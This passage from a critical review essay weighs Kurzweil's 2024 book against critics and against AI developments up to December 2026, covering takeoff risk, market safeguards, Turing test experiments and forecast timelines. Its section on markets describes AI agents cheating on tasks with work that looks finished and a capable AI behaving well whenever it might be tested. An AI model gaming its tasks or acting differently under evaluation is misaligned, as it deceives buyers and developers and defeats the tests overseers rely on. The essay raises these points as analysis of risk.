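Established writers on AI risk seem to have published very little about the 2024 book. The most direct complaint on their behalf came from an online reviewer who recommended the book and objected only to its omissions. The reviewer granted that the chapter "Peril" acknowledges unaligned AI, but thought Kurzweil ignored the people who consider such dangers grave. The reviewer named Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AI, and the biologist Kevin Esvelt on bioterrorism.

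The TIME adaptation mentions none of the three, but Kurzweil does discuss ideas that matter to them, including inner and outer misalignment, I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and "foom", a joking name for a very fast takeoff. *AI takeoff*, a reference article, defines such a takeoff as a rise in AI's abilities within minutes, days or months, and lists Yudkowsky and Bostrom among those who have examined whether it could happen.

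Kurzweil and *AI takeoff* differ mostly in attitude. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, Kurzweil expects that cutting humans out of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress". *AI takeoff* describes the same event as precarious, because an AI would gain power quickly without human control. If its goals were slightly wrong, people might not have time to notice and correct the error. The online reviewer's criticism of Kurzweil's arguments is therefore stronger than the criticism of which topics he covers. In the adaptation, Kurzweil lists the dangers without saying how likely he thinks they are, and he gives little reason to expect that alignment research will succeed before it is needed.

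Two general reviewers who don't specialize in AI risk were harsher. Joshua Huminski, who runs national security programs at a Washington think tank, wrote in the Diplomatic Courier in July 2024 that Kurzweil leaves the downsides of AI to the very end of the book and treats them as minor. In his account, Kurzweil's view is that if a state uses AI to create a new pandemic, AI will simply create new drugs and vaccines. The criticism that Kurzweil treats the downsides as minor is unfair, since he writes in his introduction that if people fail to meet the challenges of these technologies, "our very survival is in question."

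Huminski has a better argument about speed. He complains that Kurzweil describes today's technology and then jumps to a distant future, skipping "the entire middle bit". If AI changes the world as fast as Kurzweil expects, Huminski writes, people won't have time to adapt. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who himself thinks the success of regulation depends on how quickly policymakers learn. Honigmann similarly remarks in The Spectator that political systems' ability to handle such challenges has not been improving exponentially. His example is 3D-printed guns that scanners can't detect, for which Kurzweil recommends "a thoughtful re-evaluation of current regulations and policies".

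The Cato Institute's reviewer objects that Kurzweil wants AI to make the command of nuclear weapons more reliable but doesn't consider that AI might start a nuclear war. Kurzweil comes close to considering this when he asks how much discretion a defensive AI should have, but he doesn't answer the question.

### Between 2029 and the merger

Kurzweil expects AI to far surpass the best humans in most fields by 2029, but he doesn't expect people to connect their brains to the cloud until the 2030s. The gap could last from a year or two to most of a decade. During that time, people would live alongside AI that was better than them at most mental work but not yet part of them.

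A lot could happen in that time, even from hardware gains alone. By Kurzweil's figures, the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 16 months. If the link opened in 2035, a dollar would then buy about 23 times as much computing as in 2029, and a company that could afford to run 1,000 human-level AIs in 2029 could run about 23,000 for the same money. This assumes that software doesn't improve, but Kurzweil expects AI to improve itself.

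Kurzweil also needs superhuman AI to come before the merger, since he writes, "Aided by superhuman AI, we will engineer brain–computer interfaces." The merger therefore can't be what makes the first superhuman AI safe. People would have to trust that AI to help design devices for their brains. If they could do so safely, somebody would already have solved the alignment problem without a merger, and if they couldn't, the merger would give an untrustworthy AI access to their brains.

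Kurzweil might answer that humans are already merging with AI. He said in later remarks that AI is "not a brain experiment from Mars" but something humans created, and that smartphones already extend our brains. Phones do make their owners more capable, but owning one doesn't give anybody control over a superintelligent system in a data center.

The gap between human-level AI and brain interfaces could shrink if the AI arrived late or the interfaces arrived early. But Kurzweil's predictions about hardware and medicine have tended to be too early, which suggests that the gap is more likely to grow. Merging with AI would not end the problem either, because the artificial part of the mind would far outweigh the biological part. Somebody would still have to make sure that the artificial part was aligned with the person and that whoever ran the computers could not interfere with it.

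### Markets and shared power

Until the merger, people would have to rely on Kurzweil's other safeguards, including the market. He suggests that developers who want customers will build AI that does what people want. That is plausible for faults that customers can see, such as a chatbot's slow or rude replies.

Other faults are harder to spot. An AI agent that cheats on a task may hand over work that looks finished, and buyers can't punish the cheating if they don't notice it. Developers can be fooled in the same way, because they also reward answers that look right to them.

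Outside testers could help buyers by measuring how often agents cheat, but these measurements would be much less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe. The testers choose the scenarios, so the rates they find may not hold in everyday use. Cheating on a task is also very different from trying to escape human control, and nobody knows how to turn a rate of cheating into a probability of disaster. Low rates don't prove that a model is safe, because a capable AI might behave well in any situation that could be a test. A single set of results also can't show whether competition is making cheating more or less common.

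Even if customers could spot every fault, the market would protect people poorly against the worst outcomes. Buyers normally learn from bad products and switch to better ones, but they wouldn't have that chance after a large enough catastrophe. Many of the victims would also never have bought anything from the company responsible. Kurzweil himself warns that a government racing to build AI for war may put victory ahead of safety.

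Kurzweil hopes that the powers of AI will be widely shared, but Honigmann doubts that wealthy elites would let this happen. The physicist Michael Nielsen gives a reason to worry if it does happen in *ASI existential risk* (2025), which is not a review of Kurzweil. He argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence will give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than an AI that escapes control. On this view, an AI that faithfully obeys its user is still dangerous if the user wants to start a pandemic. Nielsen adds that much alignment research, though well meant, speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

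Kurzweil would counter misuse with better defenses. According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, he wants a rapid response system that could sequence a new virus in about a day and then quickly design countermeasures. He also proposes an "immune system" of protective nanobots to fight harmful ones. These ideas are sensible, but defenders would have to be ready everywhere because an attacker could choose the time and place. The protective nanobots, for example, would have to be in position around the world before the harmful ones began copying themselves.

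Kurzweil wants almost everyone to have access to AI, and nuclear weapons are a poor precedent for that. The number of active warheads fell from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440, according to the Cato Institute's review, and a few governments control them. Those governments' restraint is some evidence that people can live with a very dangerous technology when few have access to it.

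## The forecasts against events, 2025 to December 2026

In September 2026, two years after the book came out, Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the Singularity by 2045, according to the Hungarian news report *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* on itmania.hu. Only the oldest of his three forecasts has had anything like a proper test.

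### The Turing test and the bet with Kapor

In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen announced that a language model had passed a Turing test close to Turing's own design. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Each judge used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI at the same time. After five minutes the judge had to pick the person, so a judge who couldn't tell them apart would pick the AI half the time. Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 students and then with 158 people from an online survey platform. In some chats they told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test, and in others they also told it to play a detailed character, an introverted young person who knew internet slang. They later tried fifteen-minute chats with 205 new participants.

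| Model | Length of chat | Judged human, playing a character | Judged human, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 5 minutes | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 59% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 15 minutes | 56% | – |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Tripling the length of the chats made no difference to LLaMa's score. Judges took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in only 23 percent of the short chats and 17 percent of the long ones, so they were not just guessing.

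Kurzweil had said that to pass the Turing test, a program would need to hide much of its ability, and the experiments support this. Judges treated typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a person. The models could also imitate tone and humor, at least briefly, though he had listed both among the weaknesses of 2024's models. The results give less support to his view that passing would indicate human-level intelligence, because the same model passed or failed depending on whether it had instructions to play a particular character. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

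Kurzweil would probably not accept a fifteen-minute chat as a pass anyway. In 2014 he rejected the claims made for a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). His bet with Mitch Kapor has much stricter rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*. Three judges each interview one computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which adds up to 24 hours of conversation. The computer then has to pass in two ways:

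- At least two of the three judges must call it human.
- The judges must also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Even a machine exactly as convincing as a person would fail the second condition fairly often, because it would sometimes rank near the bottom by chance. Each session includes at least three such trials, and the rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

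Jones and Bergen's results therefore don't settle the bet. A judge with two hours can return to something the candidate said earlier, or teach it a new game and see whether it learns. The choice of judges also matters. The students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about campus life. A committee that includes Kapor or his nominee will pick the judges for the bet, and it could choose people who know how language models tend to fail. The rules would allow the instructions that helped GPT-4.5, though, since they let every candidate invent a life story.

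The bet is open until the end of 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed in *Bet 1* that the $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Either man can call for an early session if he raises the money for it. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. That seems reasonable to me only as a forecast about conversation, and we can infer little from it about Kurzweil's other predictions for 2029.

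### Human-level AI by 2029

*Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil's claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". With three years left, AI has come closest to this in mathematics and programming.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. No human mathematician has ever worked on that scale. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), puts the number of problems OpenAI gave the model at about 4,000, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is still some way short of the machine Kurzweil imagined, which would reveal that it wasn't human by solving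 any problem instantly.

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some projects are far larger. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even so, such a steep rise in six months makes 2029 look like a cautious date for AI that can do most AI research.

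The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the Singularity, in the sense of runaway AI progress, has already begun. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes him as saying that he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Aaronson says that if someone had sent him the news of September 2026 twenty years earlier, he would have recognized it as the start of a Singularity. But he adds that the Singularity is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that he still unloads his own dishwasher.

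Physical work is a problem for Kurzweil's forecast, because "everything that any human being can do" includes housework, nursing and plumbing. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests in minutes, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and keep what works. A robot that practices on real dishes learns more slowly and breaks some of them. Simulations help, but they have to match real kitchens. AI could therefore outdo every mathematician by 2029 and still fail Kurzweil's test because it can't do housework.

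Doing a task well in a test is also different from taking over the job. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, had settled five of them by August 2026. The only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The wrong ones included a forecast that radiologists would become obsolete. This doesn't necessarily contradict Kurzweil, who counts radiology among AI's early successes, because a program can read scans as well as a doctor without doing the rest of the doctor's work.

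Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was also wrong. Most experts once thought Kurzweil's date of 2029 far too early, but some forecasts with even earlier dates have already failed. On a Metaculus question listed beside Barnett's, forecasters in October 2025 expected AI to pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test in May 2029. They agreed with Kurzweil on the year but were far from sure of it, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

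Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has gone further, though without naming a date. Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he said in December 2026 that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". He too meant runaway progress, not the merger of humans with AI that Kurzweil predicts. Altman also wants governments to limit how far AI can surpass people in intelligence, and he was not very confident that fully automated self-improvement would go well. If governments took his advice, those limits could cause AI to miss Kurzweil's date.

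### Cheaper computing or better algorithms

If Kurzweil is right about 2029, it will be only partly because of hardware, the reason he gave. Popular accounts still give that reason, including Orf's (2026) *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*, a Popular Mechanics article that a Croatian newspaper reprinted.

AI has become cheaper much faster than computing has. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Kurzweil's 16-month doubling makes computing only about 1.7 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of nearly eight unexplained. Better algorithms probably account for much of it, though competition between sellers can also lower prices.

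Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives similar evidence about the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he writes that progress in algorithms has accounted for most of the growth in AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to test new algorithms, so cheap computing may matter even where the gains come from better software.

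Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, in which each advance helps to make the next, can still hold despite this. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is a better example of that feedback than anything on his chart of computing prices. But he used the chart to set his dates, and it leaves out most of the recent improvement.

Kurzweil has already missed one of those dates. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy enough computing to emulate a human brain by 2020, while the software "will take longer, to around 2030", in a passage quoted by the blog post *Thoughts on 'The Singularity'* (2005). By the new book's figures, $1,000 bought about 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2020, roughly 1/150 of what his 2005 estimate implies one brain needs. At the rate of hardware improvement he now gives, $1,000 would buy enough for one brain around 2029 or 2030.

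The hardware is about a decade behind Kurzweil's forecast, but capable software arrived early. Companies spent vastly more on data centers rather than wait for $1,000 hardware to match the brain. They also built language models without first reverse engineering the brain, which he had thought necessary. His date for human-level AI may still prove right because his errors about hardware and software offset each other.

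### Brain implants and longer lives

The merger has made much less progress. In clinical trials, brain implants have let some paralyzed people move a cursor or turn attempted speech into text. This helps those patients enormously, but the devices mostly carry a limited set of signals out of the brain. Kurzweil's merger requires signals to travel in both directions, fast enough for artificial neurons to take part in thinking. It also requires healthy people to want the devices. He doesn't expect simple interfaces to be in daily use until the mid-2030s, so this forecast hasn't failed. The nanobots meant to follow remain hypothetical, and Altman lists them among the discoveries that future AI might make.

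Kurzweil now talks about the merger with AI as if it were well under way. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), which describes him as an advisor to the brain-interface company Subsense, he says that people have already put language and purpose inside a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". This is partly right, since people have always extended their abilities with tools. But the forecast for 2045 should be judged by what Kurzweil predicted in the book, which was nanobots in the neocortex and a millionfold increase in intelligence. If using a chatbot counts as merging with AI, the forecast has already come true and we learn nothing from it.

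The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that anyone would survive such an increase. In a Nautilus article quoted by Fortune, she argues that even if microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness, "the person who remains may not even be you" after too many changes. People who enhanced themselves might unknowingly end their own lives.

Schneider's objection is harder for Kurzweil to dismiss than Gómez-Marín's claim that computers cannot be conscious, because she grants, for the sake of argument, that the chips preserve consciousness. Kurzweil also thinks a mind is defined by what it does, and a mind with a million times the capacity would do very different things. He can reply that adults are very different from the infants they were, and that gradual change doesn't kill anybody. That reply works best for slow enhancement, but by his own figures the digital part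 of the mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part as soon as the link to the cloud opened. Schneider shows that asking the person who woke up would not tell a patient whether the original person had survived, because the person who woke up would remember being the patient either way. She doesn't show that the original person would be gone, but the uncertainty might put many people off.

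The date Kurzweil gives for longer lives has barely moved closer. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he said aging could stop being a one-way process within about a decade. That points to about 2036, just past the book's 2029–2035 window. In 2001 he had also thought it was ten years away. AI may well speed up the search for drugs, but a trial that starts in 2027 can follow its patients for only eight years by 2035. That could be long enough to show that a treatment slows some disease of old age, but it is a short time in which to show that people are gaining a year of life expectancy every year.

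### John Quiggin's dissent

The Australian economist John Quiggin doubts that superhuman AI is close. His October 2026 post, Quiggin (2026), *The Singularity has been postponed*, is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Most of it is his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, which he first posted on the blog Crooked Timber as John Q (2005), *Singularity draft review*. His new introduction offers no evidence about what AI can do. He writes that a recent debate about AI and economic growth reminded him of the review, which he thinks already contains the relevant analysis.

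In 2005 Quiggin took seriously only Kurzweil's appeal to Moore's law. He pointed out that computers were improving rapidly while transport had hardly changed, and that biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the Pill. He argued that the effect of cheaper computing on the economy depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If it is above one, people buy so much more computing that their total spending on it rises, and computing makes up a growing share of the economy. If it is below one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy continues as before. The share stays steady only if the elasticity is very close to one, which Quiggin compared to a knife-edge. He was unconvinced that the Singularity was near but refused to rule it out.

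*The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), published in late November, applies the same reasoning to the companies building data centers. If superintelligent agents arrive, Quiggin writes, AI will take over the economy. Otherwise AI may transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone, in which case investors will lose most of their money. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at present, but says nobody can tell for sure.

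The rapid fall in AI prices makes his knife-edge, a demand elasticity of 1, matter more than it did in 2005. If the price of AI work falls 13-fold in a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate, spending would rise by about 67 percent with an elasticity of 1.2 and fall by about 40 percent with an elasticity of 0.8. When the price of computing halved every two years, the same elasticities would have changed annual spending by only about 7 percent either way. Many buyers complicate this calculation by switching to better models instead of paying less for the old ones.

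Quiggin's argument is much stronger about growth than about AI's abilities. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but think growth above 10 percent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent more reasonable, which would still be massive for a rich country. Slow growth would therefore count against the material abundance Kurzweil expects soon after 2029, but would not prove him wrong about 2029 itself. If investors did lose their money, there would also be less to spend on the computers on which his later dates depend.
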